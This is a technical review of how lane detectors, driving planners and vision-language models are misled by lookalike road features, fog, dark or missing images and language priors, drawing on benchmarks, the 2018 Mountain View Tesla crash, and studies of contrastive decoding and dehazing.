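Zhang and colleagues combined pairs of illusions in a small experiment for LanEvil++, with 100 images for each pair. The accuracy of GANet, a keypoint network, fell by an average of 8.9 points with two illusions, compared with 7.5 points for single illusions in the main test. It fell by 9.2 points with shadows and reflections together, but by 10.0 with reflections alone in the main test. The two tests used different images, so the smaller drop does not mean that adding shadows helped. The experiment is too small and too loosely matched to the main test to show how two illusions interact.

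The missing test would be fairly easy to build because CARLA can render each scene in several densities of fog. Researchers could apply the crossed design in CARLA, with a tyre mark as the spurious cue.

### Effects on steering

An error in one image does not always make the car steer wrongly, because the steering software also uses earlier frames and limits sudden turns. To test the whole process from image to steering, Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, to the simulator. They chose eight scenes, two from each category, and ran each five times. A run counted as a failure if the car moved sideways by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds.

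For road damage, 92 per cent of frames led to a deviation of that size, and in one scene tyre marks led the car into a wall. Road damage caused the smallest loss of accuracy in the image tests, but a small average loss can include a few scenes in which a false line leads straight across the lane. The published account gives no failure rate for OpenPilot in the same scenes without damage, so it does not show how much of the 92 per cent the damage caused.

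The original study also tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which stops when it encounters a lane line. It stopped in six of eight scenes. LanEvil++ instead tested LMDrive, which controls a car using a vision-language model. LMDrive's failure rate was 11.25 per cent in ordinary scenes and 77.5 per cent in scenes with illusions.

The researchers also built a miniature road course with shadows and textured patches that imitated road damage. A small robot using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without these illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second robot, using vision-language models, completed 23 without them and 4 with them. In the first robot's failures, shadows partly hid the real lane boundaries, as fog would, causing the network to misjudge the centre of the lane.

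### Training detectors to ignore lookalikes

LanEvil proposes a training method called Attention Area Mixing. The method finds images on which the detector does worse than average, then calculates which regions most influence the detector's output. If a region has a strong influence but barely overlaps a real lane line, the method cuts it out and pastes it into other training images. The detector then trains on many patches like those associated with its past mistakes, with labels that still mark only the real lanes.

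The training experiments suggest a similar remedy, which is to add images where the spurious cue is wrong. Adding such images raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points across LaneATT and UFLD, a row-wise network. Other methods, such as hiding random patches or blending two images, gained less than 1.5 points. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so preparing a network for adversarial attacks can evidently fail to help it against other kinds of disturbance.

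LanEvil++ adds regions that the network had largely ignored, which raised the gain to 4.2 points. The illusions had lowered LaneATT's score by 5.3 points and UFLD's by 4.4. The gain may not come entirely from ignoring lookalikes, since extra variety in training can also help a network find ordinary lines. On images with general damage, such as snow or blur, the method was 1 to 2 points better than its rivals in several conditions. This suggests that it does not reduce performance in bad weather, but does not show how the detector would behave when a lookalike and bad weather occur together.

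For vision-language models, the researchers added learned text before each question to direct the model to things affecting the road. Together with the image method, this raised the models' scores by 3.8 points. A ChatGPT model assigned the scores by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so they measure the quality of descriptions, not how accurately the models locate lanes.

### The Mountain View crash

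A vision system can also mistake a real painted line for the correct one when the line belongs to a different lane. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver assistance system engaged. An exit lane split off to its left. The gore, the paved triangle between the exit lane and the highway, ended at a concrete barrier.

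According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot steered left 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 metres from the barrier. Two seconds later, the car was in the middle of the gore. It no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph. It struck the damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

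The air was clear and the road was dry, but the line between the Tesla's lane and the gore to its left had worn away along the first half of the gore. The line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. A system that followed the more visible line would have steered into the gore.

Tesla's engineers suggested that Autopilot had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had identified a stronger line on the left, or both. Only the second explanation would involve reliance on a lookalike, since the first would be a failure to detect the lane. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that heavy damage to the car's computer had left investigators without video that might have shown what happened.

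The sun was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's direction and about 26 degrees above the horizon. When investigators drove the route a few days later, glare was minor and they could see the lines, but they could not determine the glare's effect on the Tesla's camera. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered into the gore because its vision software had a limited ability to keep to the correct lane. It also blamed the driver's lack of response, which it attributed to distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance on Autopilot.

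Data from the car suggest that the error was not random. On two earlier mornings, Autopilot had steered left in what appeared to be the same area, and the driver had corrected it within two seconds. He had also told a friend that the car had almost hit the barrier there. The car's log contained no location data, so investigators inferred the place from his daily routine. The repetition suggests that something about that stretch of road was responsible. The worn line is a plausible cause, but the NTSB stopped short of saying that it caused the turn.

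Tesla later changed how its software identifies lanes and added an immediate warning for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lines. The NTSB did not know whether these changes would have prevented the crash. The state also painted chevrons inside the gore. Tesla said the chevrons would not have affected the software installed at the time, but might help newer versions distinguish a gore from a lane.

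The crash is separate from the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility. It shows that weather records alone cannot identify every case of weak evidence. Even on a sunny morning, a worn road line can have lost most of its contrast while the next line is almost untouched. Fog affects two lines at the same distance more evenly.

### Removed markings that reappear

When road crews move a lane, they often remove the old lines by grinding them off or blasting them with high-pressure water. Either method can leave a strip with a different texture or colour, known as a ghost marking. The strip may be hard to see on a dry road under an overcast sky, but when wet it can hold a smoother film of water than the surrounding road and reflect a lamp or the low sun towards the camera. Low sun from the side can also cast a noticeable shadow along the edge of a shallow groove.

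Water affects new paint in the opposite way. Road paint usually contains small glass beads that send headlight beams back towards the car. *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings* (2019), a paper on lane departure warning in rain at night, explains that water bends light differently from air. A layer of water over a conventional marking therefore directs much of the returned light away from the driver and camera.

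A wet night can be more misleading than fog because it can make a ghost marking stand out more than real paint. In an invented example, new paint differs from the dry road by 100 brightness levels and a ghost marking differs by 5. Rain reduces the paint's contrast to 20 levels, while the reflection of an oncoming headlamp raises the ghost marking's to 40. Since both are at the same distance, fog alone would have weakened them by the same factor, leaving the paint's contrast 20 times as strong as the ghost marking's.

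A ghost marking is also harder to reject by shape than most lookalikes, because it once marked a real lane and still has the right width, spacing and gentle curves. It would pass Aly's length and straightness rules, and a network trained to check whether two lines run parallel might accept it too. In a construction zone, the old pair of lines may form a complete lane that leads towards a barrier. The best evidence against a ghost marking may come from other sources, such as a current map or the path of the cars ahead, although the same marks can mislead those cars' drivers.

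The false alarms over blacked-out lines in the Australian road trial show that a system can react to old markings even in dry weather. Repeating such a trial on the same road in the wet, under a low sun and with oncoming headlights would show how many false alarms each condition adds.

### The moon as a traffic light

Vision systems can also mistake other lights for traffic signals. In 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video in which the car's display repeatedly showed an amber traffic light where a low, yellowish moon hung above the road. This is a single anecdote, but a low moon can resemble an amber light in both size and colour. The full moon appears about half a degree wide, the same as a 30-centimetre traffic-light lens seen from about 34 metres away. Air near the horizon removes more blue light than red, so a low moon often looks yellow or orange.

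By day, a vision system can recognise a traffic light by its lit lens and also by the dark housing, the pole and the two unlit lamps. At night, these other cues may disappear, leaving only a coloured disc. Fog can have the same effect because it dims the lens and the housing by the same factor, and the lens, being much brighter to begin with, stays visible when the housing does not. The system then has less evidence to distinguish a signal from a street lamp, a tail light or the moon.

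A vision system can use movement to tell a traffic signal from the moon. If a car 34 metres from a signal drives 17 metres closer, the lens appears twice as wide, while the moon appears the same size. A map of junctions can also help, since a signal on an open stretch of motorway is unlikely. But a system that relies too heavily on the map would ignore a temporary signal at roadworks.

### Planted lookalikes

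Some researchers create false cues to test how easily a driving system can be misled. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) showed that altered patches of road surface could make automated lane-centring software steer a car out of its lane. In other experiments, driver assistance systems have reacted to images of people or lane lines projected onto a road. Both LanEvil studies exclude such attacks, but they measure steering failures using the attack success rate, a metric from *Dirty Road Can Attack*.

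An attacker can try many patterns and plant the one that affects the software most, whereas a tar seam misleads it only by chance. A high success rate for planted patterns therefore shows that the software can be made to fail, but is weak evidence of how often ordinary roads will cause the same failure. A defence that recognises known attack patterns may not help with seams, just as adversarial training did not help with shadows and tyre marks.

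Projected images show up best in the dark, so experiments with them tend to take place in low light. These experiments don't isolate the effect of poor visibility, because darkness makes the projection clearer as well as making unlit parts of the real scene fainter. A proper test would keep the projected image equally bright and vary only the visibility of the real lane line.

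## Vision-language models that answer from expectation

A lane detector that cannot see the paint can report that it found no line, whereas a vision-language model is more likely to answer anyway. If a user uploads a photograph of solid grey fog and asks what colour the traffic light is, the model may reply "green" as fluently as on a clear day. The spurious cue can come from outside the image, either from the wording of the question, which implies that there is a traffic light, or from a common association, such as the one between offices and computers.

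### How the model combines an image with words

Most of these models consist of a vision encoder attached to a language model. The encoder converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a visual token. As Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing without Looking*, another component then converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The visual tokens and the question form a single sequence, from which the language model predicts the answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token w a score L_w, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

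P(w) = exp(L_w) / Σ_u exp(L_u)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens u. The probabilities add up to one whatever the image contains, so some word always comes out on top, even when the visual tokens carry no useful information.

The language model has usually learned from a vast amount of text before its developers connect it to an encoder. It therefore already favours words that tend to go together, a preference called its language prior. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes an office and mentions a computer that isn't there. The paper also shows LLaVA-1.5, an open model, continuing the same opening words in much the same way for two completely different images.

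Information from the image passes into the text tokens partway through the language model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) traced this in *YARD* by setting some of the model's internal values to zero. Erasing the visual tokens at the first layer clearly reduced performance, but erasing them near the last layer made little difference. Erasing the text tokens instead reduced accuracy to zero. In the middle layers, the text tokens drew most heavily on the parts of the image that showed the relevant objects.

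The same network therefore generates the sentence whether or not the image has contributed much to it. The model also predicts each word partly from the words it has already generated, so an early mention of a traffic light makes further details about the light more likely. Fluency comes from the language model and is poor evidence that the image supports the answer.

### Questions about images that were never there

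The simplest way to measure the language prior is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in 20 categories that referred to an accompanying image, then sent them without one to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind testers often use, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

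The invented details included car number plates and medical findings. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose several kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times for each kind, and it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result. A plausible reason is that people usually write about a medical image because something is wrong.

Many of the invented answers were also correct. The researchers tested four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

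Asadi and colleagues obtained a more extreme result with a small language model that could not process images. They trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions not in its training data, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they sent the question as if an image were attached. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that it can answer without the image, and this result suggests that they will miss some.

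### What a high score without images proves

The X-ray result proves that answers can be guessed from the questions, because a model with no access to images could have used nothing else. It doesn't show how a vision-language model would behave when given a clear X-ray. A person who can name the colour of most bananas without looking would still notice a green one when they saw it.

Asadi and colleagues call a model's accuracy without images the "non-visual component" of its performance and the rest the visual component. This split can understate how much the model uses images. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with images and 70 without. The visual component is then the 20 answers the model could not get from the wording alone, but the model may have used the image for all 90.

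Lucky guesses also inflate the share of accuracy that a model retains without images. If a model scores 60 per cent on four-choice questions with images and 45 per cent without them, it retains 75 per cent of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, which is 42 per cent of the model's accuracy with images.

Comparing individual answers has a similar limit. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels an answer "mirage-like" by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. The study treats this label as a proxy. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, because two identical answers may have come from different sources.

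Questions whose wording gives little help can distinguish a model that ignores the image from a test that can be answered without it. POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, nearly meets this condition. Lan and colleagues tested seven open models on it. The models' accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.57 without an image, which is close to chance, and between 0.94 and 0.98 with a clear image, so they must have been using the image.

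Another way is to change the image so that the expected answer becomes wrong. Lan and colleagues took photographs containing the object in question and used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The correct answer was now always "no", but six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. If the POPE benchmark asks about present and absent objects equally often, the models' results on its ordinary images imply a false "yes" rate of only about 1 to 9 per cent.

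The researchers also measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", using the difference between their log probabilities. With no image, the models showed little preference. After the swap, with the same question, they still leaned towards "yes". Most of the lean behind these errors must therefore come from the rest of the scene rather than from the question's wording. This makes the scene a context cue, as in the earlier experiments with mismatched backgrounds. Some of the replacements may have been imperfect, though, and another example of the original object may have remained elsewhere in the photograph.

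Two weaker edits led to more "yes" answers. The models answered "yes" in 67 to 94 per cent of cases when black pixels covered exactly the area of the object, and in 44 to 84 per cent when a black rectangle covered it. The swap is the better test because the exact mask leaves a silhouette, and a black shape with the outline of a cat is fair evidence of a cat.

### When the wording wins over a clear image

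*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on images that conflict with the language prior. The models receive a photograph and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text suggests volleyball, but the photograph shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball.

The researchers also asked simple questions about each photograph, such as "Is anyone playing soccer?", "Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the women playing volleyball?" They then took the captions that the model had completed wrongly without the image, and compared those it completed correctly with the image to those where it repeated the mistake.

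Four models answered the first kind of question correctly in 64 to 93 per cent of the cases where they repeated the mistake, so they often identified soccer in the image. But they correctly rejected the false description, such as women playing volleyball, in only 16 to 30 per cent of these cases, compared with 53 to 61 per cent of the cases where seeing the image had corrected the mistake. In many of these failures, therefore, the models matched the right activity to the wrong people, which means they misread the image as well as favouring the text.

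A purer case arises when a model answers all the questions about the image correctly and still fills the gap wrongly. Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the language prior as

p = P(text-only guess) / [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

with both probabilities calculated without the image. Among captions for which the model had answered every question about the image correctly, final accuracy was between 92.6 and 98.3 per cent when p was below 0.99, and between 89.9 and 95.6 per cent when it was higher. A very strong prior thus cost each model between 1.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The wording can override information that the model has extracted from the image, but it rarely does so in this test.

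Small changes in wording can also change the answer. In one caption, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her", and the researchers changed this phrase to "holding in front of her". They chose such pairs because the new version weakened the prior, so the examples show that the effect exists but not how common it is. They also report that larger models overcame simple conflicts more often, and suggest future tests with incomplete or ambiguous images, which fog could produce.

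### Answers from damaged images

Lan and colleagues tested a milder loss of information by blacking out part of each image or mixing the image with random noise. The table gives their results on POPE. At 75 per cent noise, each pixel is one part original image and three parts noise.

| Model | Clear image | 75% blacked out | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
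| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The researchers consider the fall in accuracy surprisingly small for such severe damage, but a model that relied entirely on the image could do equally well on the blacked-out photographs. If it answered "no" whenever it could not find the object, it would correctly answer the half of the questions that ask about absent objects. If the visible quarter of the image showed enough of the object to identify it in 55 per cent of the other questions, total accuracy would be about 78 per cent.

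These accuracy figures also do not show whether the models missed objects that were present or reported objects that were absent. Noise can lead a model to make both errors, as the experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues showed.

With "unknown" available as a third answer, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81 per cent of questions under heavy noise and Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78 per cent, yet neither chose it when there was no image. Most of the other models hardly ever chose it.

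*SpaceDG* tests a harder skill, judging the distances, directions, sizes and numbers of objects in photographs of rooms. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed each room as a three-dimensional model and simulated nine kinds of image damage, including haze, low light, motion blur and heavy compression. The damage did not change the correct answers. They gave 1,102 questions to 25 models and 900 of those questions to people. The table shows the percentage scores of people and of the two models that they also tested without images.

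| | Clear image | Average of nine kinds of damage | Low light | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.4 | 59.5 | 51.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 46.2 | 42.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1 | 42.1 | 36.1 | 33.5 |

The last column affects how to interpret the others. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 15.6 points higher with a clear image than with no image, but only 2.6 points higher with a dark one. The 13-point drop in low light therefore removed about five-sixths of the benefit of having an image, compared with about half for GPT-5.4.

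The comparison could also show whether a damaged image is worse than none. If a model scored lower with the damaged image than without any image, that would suggest the image was misleading it. Gemma-4-26B scored 23.5 in low light, less than either of the other models scored without an image. But Zhou and colleagues did not report Gemma's score without images, so it may simply be a weaker model.

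Zhou and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and sorted its errors into four types. In attribution errors, the model names the wrong kind of damage, such as overexposure instead of haze, and bases its reasoning on that mistake. Distorted spatial relations are mistakes about direction or relative position. Artefact-induced errors occur when compression, blur or low resolution creates false patterns that affect counts and measurements. In one heavily compressed image, the model described two bags on a rack after noting the blocky distortion. In low-visibility guessing, the model's reasoning notes that the image is poor, but the model still gives a confident answer. It described one photograph as extremely dark, then stated that a microwave was significantly larger than a pillow. Given a clear image, it had chosen the pillow as the longer of the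 two. The permitted answers included "cannot tell".

In the terms used for lane detectors, a false pattern is a lookalike, while a confident guess about a dark image relies on the prior. The classification can suggest causes, but the researchers give no count for each type, and one answer can belong to several. Written reasoning is also weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, since Asadi and colleagues found that models produced equally convincing visual explanations for images that did not exist.

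Drawing models' attention to the damage did not help much. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to name the type of damage before reasoning about the question, its score fell from 48.8 to 47.0. Telling five general-purpose models the type and severity of the damage raised their average scores by 0.6 to 1.4 points, but did not help models already specialised in spatial tasks.

Further training had a much larger effect. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on *SpaceDG*'s separate set of about a million questions raised its score from 42.1 to 66.1 on damaged images, above the human score, and from 49.1 to 73.2 on clear ones. Since the two gains are almost identical, most of the improvement probably came from learning the task rather than learning to cope with damage. Some may have come from regularities in the questions, as with the X-ray model. Testing the retrained model without images would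 show whether it did.

### Hallucinations and omissions on the road

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, tested three models on street photographs, looking for three kinds of error. They darkened the photographs, added motion blur or covered part of each with a rectangle. One model, Qwen2-VL, writes answers. The other two, CLIP and SigLIP, match images with text, and Cheng and Li used them to pick the most likely objects from a list.

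The hallucination rate is the average share of object types named by the model that are not in the scene. The critical omission rate is the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one type of safety-critical object that is present, such as a pedestrian or a traffic sign. The safety misinterpretation rate is the share of wrong answers to "Is it safe to proceed forward?" The table gives the rates for clear images and for the most severe level of each kind of damage.

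| Model | Error | Clear | Low light | Motion blur | Partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Hallucination | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| CLIP | Critical omission | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| CLIP | Safety misinterpretation | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SigLIP | Hallucination | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| SigLIP | Critical omission | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| SigLIP | Safety misinterpretation | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
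| Qwen2-VL | Hallucination | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-VL | Critical omission | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2-VL | Safety misinterpretation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Cheng and Li's figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that damage to the image causes severe failures. Hallucinations rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in low light and under motion blur, and fell when a rectangle covered part of the image. Omissions were already very common on clear images. A model that can name only a few objects will leave something out of any busy street scene, whatever the visibility.

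Qwen2-VL's 100 per cent failure rate is weak evidence about its safety, because the researchers counted ambiguous answers as failures. Even for clear images, their software could read a decision in only 4 per cent of the model's answers. An uncertain reply to a dark photograph may be reasonable, but it was scored the same as a confident "yes" when a pedestrian was in the road.

The study also cannot show that the invented objects came from expectation. That would require checking whether the models tended to invent objects common in streets, or whether they named the same objects when given no image.

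### Driving questions without a view of the road

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced the *DriveBench* benchmark in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* It contains 19,200 video frames and 20,498 questions about what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. They tested 12 models with clear images, with no image, and with images damaged in 15 ways, including by fog, rain, snow, darkness, water on the lens and camera failure.

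The models scored about as well without images as with clear ones. When images were severely damaged, the models often gave plausible answers that the images could not support. They showed some ability to identify the damage, but mentioned it only when the researchers asked directly.

Xie and colleagues attribute much of this apparent resilience to the tests. They based their own test, *DriveBench*, on a dataset in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of multiple-choice questions about what the car would do. A model that always gave this answer would get the same score in any weather. They rebalanced these questions for *DriveBench*, but open-ended answers pose another problem. Many automatic scoring methods reward words that match a reference answer, so advice to slow down and watch for pedestrians can score well on almost any street.

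The benchmark therefore provides strong evidence that such scores do not reveal when images are missing, and weaker evidence that models ignore clear images. Some of its examples do show a model relying on a spurious cue in a clear image. When asked which way a vehicle was moving, GPT-4o sometimes answered based on the vehicle's position in the frame instead of the direction it was facing.

### Planners that follow their own speed

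Something similar happens in driving systems that use no language. A planner predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds, usually from camera images and the car's speed and acceleration. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that replacing the camera images with blank ones left planning largely unaffected, even though object detection failed completely. Planners that used only camera images did much worse than a simple network that used only the car's own motion.

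These were open-loop tests, which compare the predicted path with the path a human driver took in a recording. A car travelling at 15 metres per second will usually be about 45 metres farther on after three seconds, so its speed alone gives a good prediction. Its acceleration is even more informative, because if the driver has started to brake for a pedestrian, the planner can predict further braking without any information about the pedestrian. The planner doesn't have this clue when it is driving the car itself, because no human has reacted first.

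The result is more revealing than a high score on leaky multiple-choice questions, where identical choices can have different causes. Two paths that both lie close to the recorded one must also lie close to each other, so the camera images can have had little effect on the planner's output in these ordinary scenes. Testers could check whether the images might have more effect in an emergency by adding a stationary lorry to them and leaving the speed and acceleration unchanged.

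### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding is meant to remove the language prior while the model generates text. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) adapted the idea from text generation to images. The method builds on the finding that models rely more on language priors when an image is unclear. With distorted images, for example, they were more likely to invent objects that often appear with a dining table.

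The method runs the model twice, with the original image and with a copy covered in random noise. It then combines the two logits for each possible next word:

L_new = (1 + a) L_original − a L_noisy

The constant a sets the strength of the correction. The formula is equivalent to L_original + a (L_original − L_noisy), so a word's score rises in proportion to how much it depended on the undamaged image.

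Suppose that a photograph shows a desk with a plant but no computer. The logits below are invented, and a is 1.

| Next word | Original image | Noisy image | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "computer" | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| "plant" | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If these were the only two words, the model would choose "computer" with a probability of 62 per cent before the correction. Noise barely affects the score for "computer", because it comes mostly from the association between desks and computers. The score for "plant" falls sharply because it depends on the image. After the correction, "plant" has a probability of 69 per cent.

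In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the 2023 method raised the accuracy of three older models on POPE by only 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. *ClearSight* (2025) notes that processing a second image makes the model much slower, and that subtracting the language prior can make its text less coherent, since the prior also supplies grammar and ordinary phrasing.

A more basic objection is that noise does not isolate the prior. If the plant were large enough to recognise through the noise, its second logit might be 2.3 instead of 1.0. Its combined score would then be 2.7, and "computer" would again score higher. Zhao and colleagues found that answers from distorted images kept more than 30 per cent of the image-related words in the normal answers. They proposed using an unrelated photograph for the second run, which reduced the overlap to about 0.1 per cent. This works only if the two photographs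 have little in common. Two frames from a car's camera would both show a road and other vehicles, so the method could suppress words for things that were there.

Chen and colleagues tested the objection in *YARD* by subtracting the second set of logits directly from the first, without giving the original extra weight. They argued that this should do little harm to correct words if the second set contained only the prior. With pixel noise, one measure of invented objects in captions rose from 23.0 to 28.7. Their own method keeps a coarse summary of the whole image in the second run but discards the detailed patches halfway through the language model. With this method, the measure rose only from 19.7 to 21.0.

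The test supports the claim that pixel noise is an impure probe of language bias, but the test is not a pure measure either. Removing the image produced a rise of only 2.3 points, which the researchers attribute partly to logits that had little connection with the image in question. A small rise can therefore mean either that the run without the image isolated the prior or that it was irrelevant.

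Contrastive decoding is also limited in fog, because it amplifies what the image contributes to the answer, and the image contributes least when visibility is worst. If the original photograph is already so foggy that "computer" scores 2.8 and "plant" 1.1, adding noise might lower "plant" only to 1.0 and leave "computer" unchanged. The correction then raises "plant" to just 1.2, and the model still writes "computer".

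## Whether image restoration and additional sensors help

Like contrastive decoding, software that removes fog from an image before detection can use only the information the camera recorded. An additional sensor can supply new information, but it also introduces new cases where different things look alike.

### Inverting the fog formula

Dehazing software estimates what a foggy scene would look like in clear air. Rearranging the fog formula gives

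J(x) = [I(x) − A] / t(x) + A

The software subtracts the atmospheric light from the recorded brightness, divides the result by the transmission t, and adds the atmospheric light back. The division restores the lost contrast but multiplies camera noise by the same factor, which is about 7 where t is 0.14 and 50 where t is 0.02. At a factor of 50, a rounding error of half a brightness level becomes an error of 25 levels.

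The table uses the earlier example of a seam 10 metres away and a painted line 50 metres away, with a visibility of 100 metres. It assumes camera noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels and a perfect estimate of transmission.

| | Contrast with asphalt | Noise | Contrast divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, foggy image | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Line, restored image | 100 | 14 | 7 |
| Seam, foggy image | 27 | 2 | 14 |
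| Seam, restored image | 40 | 3 | 14 |

Restoration gives the line more contrast than the seam again, which could correct a detector that picks the feature with the most contrast. But it doesn't make the line any easier to tell from noise, and the seam is still twice as clear by that measure. A detector that already accounts for noise would gain nothing.

The software also has to estimate the transmission, which depends on distance, and an ordinary photograph does not record distance. The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, assumes that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains something nearly black in at least one colour channel. If the darkest value in a patch is grey, the method attributes the grey to fog. A pale sky or a white lorry may contain nothing dark, so the method can mistake it for thick fog and distort it.

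### Detail that the camera never recorded

Newer restorers are neural networks trained on pairs of clear and foggy images. Suppose a road with a fresh line and a road with a worn one look identical through thick fog. A network trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel will do best by producing the average of the two, a faint line. A generative restorer, which is trained to produce realistic images, may instead draw one of the two roads in sharp detail.

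In both cases, the restorer's prior has become part of the image. A detector that receives a crisp white line cannot distinguish it from one the camera recorded, and may report it with high confidence. The error is harder to catch than if the detector had filled in the line itself, because its confidence score could then have reflected the poor quality of the original image.

Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, warn that generative models often invent content when they remove fog. They tried to prevent this by prompting Flux, an image-editing model, to preserve the layout of the scene and keep cars, pedestrians and traffic lights unchanged. On photographs of real fog, a detector scored 37.3 per cent without restoration, 37.8 per cent after Flux edited the images with this prompt, and 29.5 per cent when the prompt was "Remove fog".

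These scores are mean average precision (mAP), which rises when a detector finds objects and places boxes accurately, and falls when it makes false detections. The researchers did not count invented objects. Image editors often work at a lower resolution than the original photograph, and resizing can shift an object from its labelled position, so some of the loss with the short instruction may come from misplaced boxes.

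### Better-looking images and better detection

Aryashad and colleagues compared 34 ways of removing fog, including combinations of methods, using the same object detector throughout. They tested them on clear street photographs with artificial fog added and on photographs taken in real fog. The best method for artificial fog was DehazeFormer, a network they had trained on the same kind of images. It raised mAP from 22.95 to 25.57 per cent, almost the 25.60 per cent that the detector achieved on the clear originals.

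In real fog, the same network lowered mAP from 37.32 to 35.63 per cent. Only six of the 34 methods improved detection, and the largest gain, from a version of DehazeFormer trained on other images, was 0.7 percentage points. In real fog, every method worsened segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a surface such as road. A restorer can evidently learn to reverse the formula used to create artificial fog without learning to remove real fog.

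Twelve people and a language model also rated the appearance of the restored images. Flux, with the detailed instructions, scored higher for visibility than the specially trained DehazeFormer, at 4.30 out of 5 against 4.07. But the detector did better on artificial fog with DehazeFormer, scoring 25.57 per cent against 23.76 per cent with Flux. Speed is another obstacle. DehazeFormer took about 1.25 seconds per image on the researchers' graphics card, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 19 metres in that time. Flux took more than 30 seconds on a server.

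In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) found a sharper conflict between how an image looks and how useful it is. They used the CARLA simulator to produce 666 driving scenes, each in clear air and with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, defined by the 5 per cent threshold. They then compared dehazing with training the detector on foggy images. The table gives mAP from 0 to 1. The same kind of detector scored 0.692 when trained and tested on clear images.

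| Method | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, no dehazing | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Trained on clear images, DehazeFormer | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| Trained on clear images, dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Trained on foggy images, no dehazing | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

The dark channel prior's output scored lower than the untreated foggy images on a standard measure of structural similarity to the clear originals. Yet it helped the detector more than the unmodified DehazeFormer did. Further training on *FogDrive* images made DehazeFormer's output by far the most similar to the originals, but the detector still did no better with it than with the dark channel prior. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the detector needs strong outlines and contrast, which the dark channel prior exaggerates, more than it needs accurate colours and textures.

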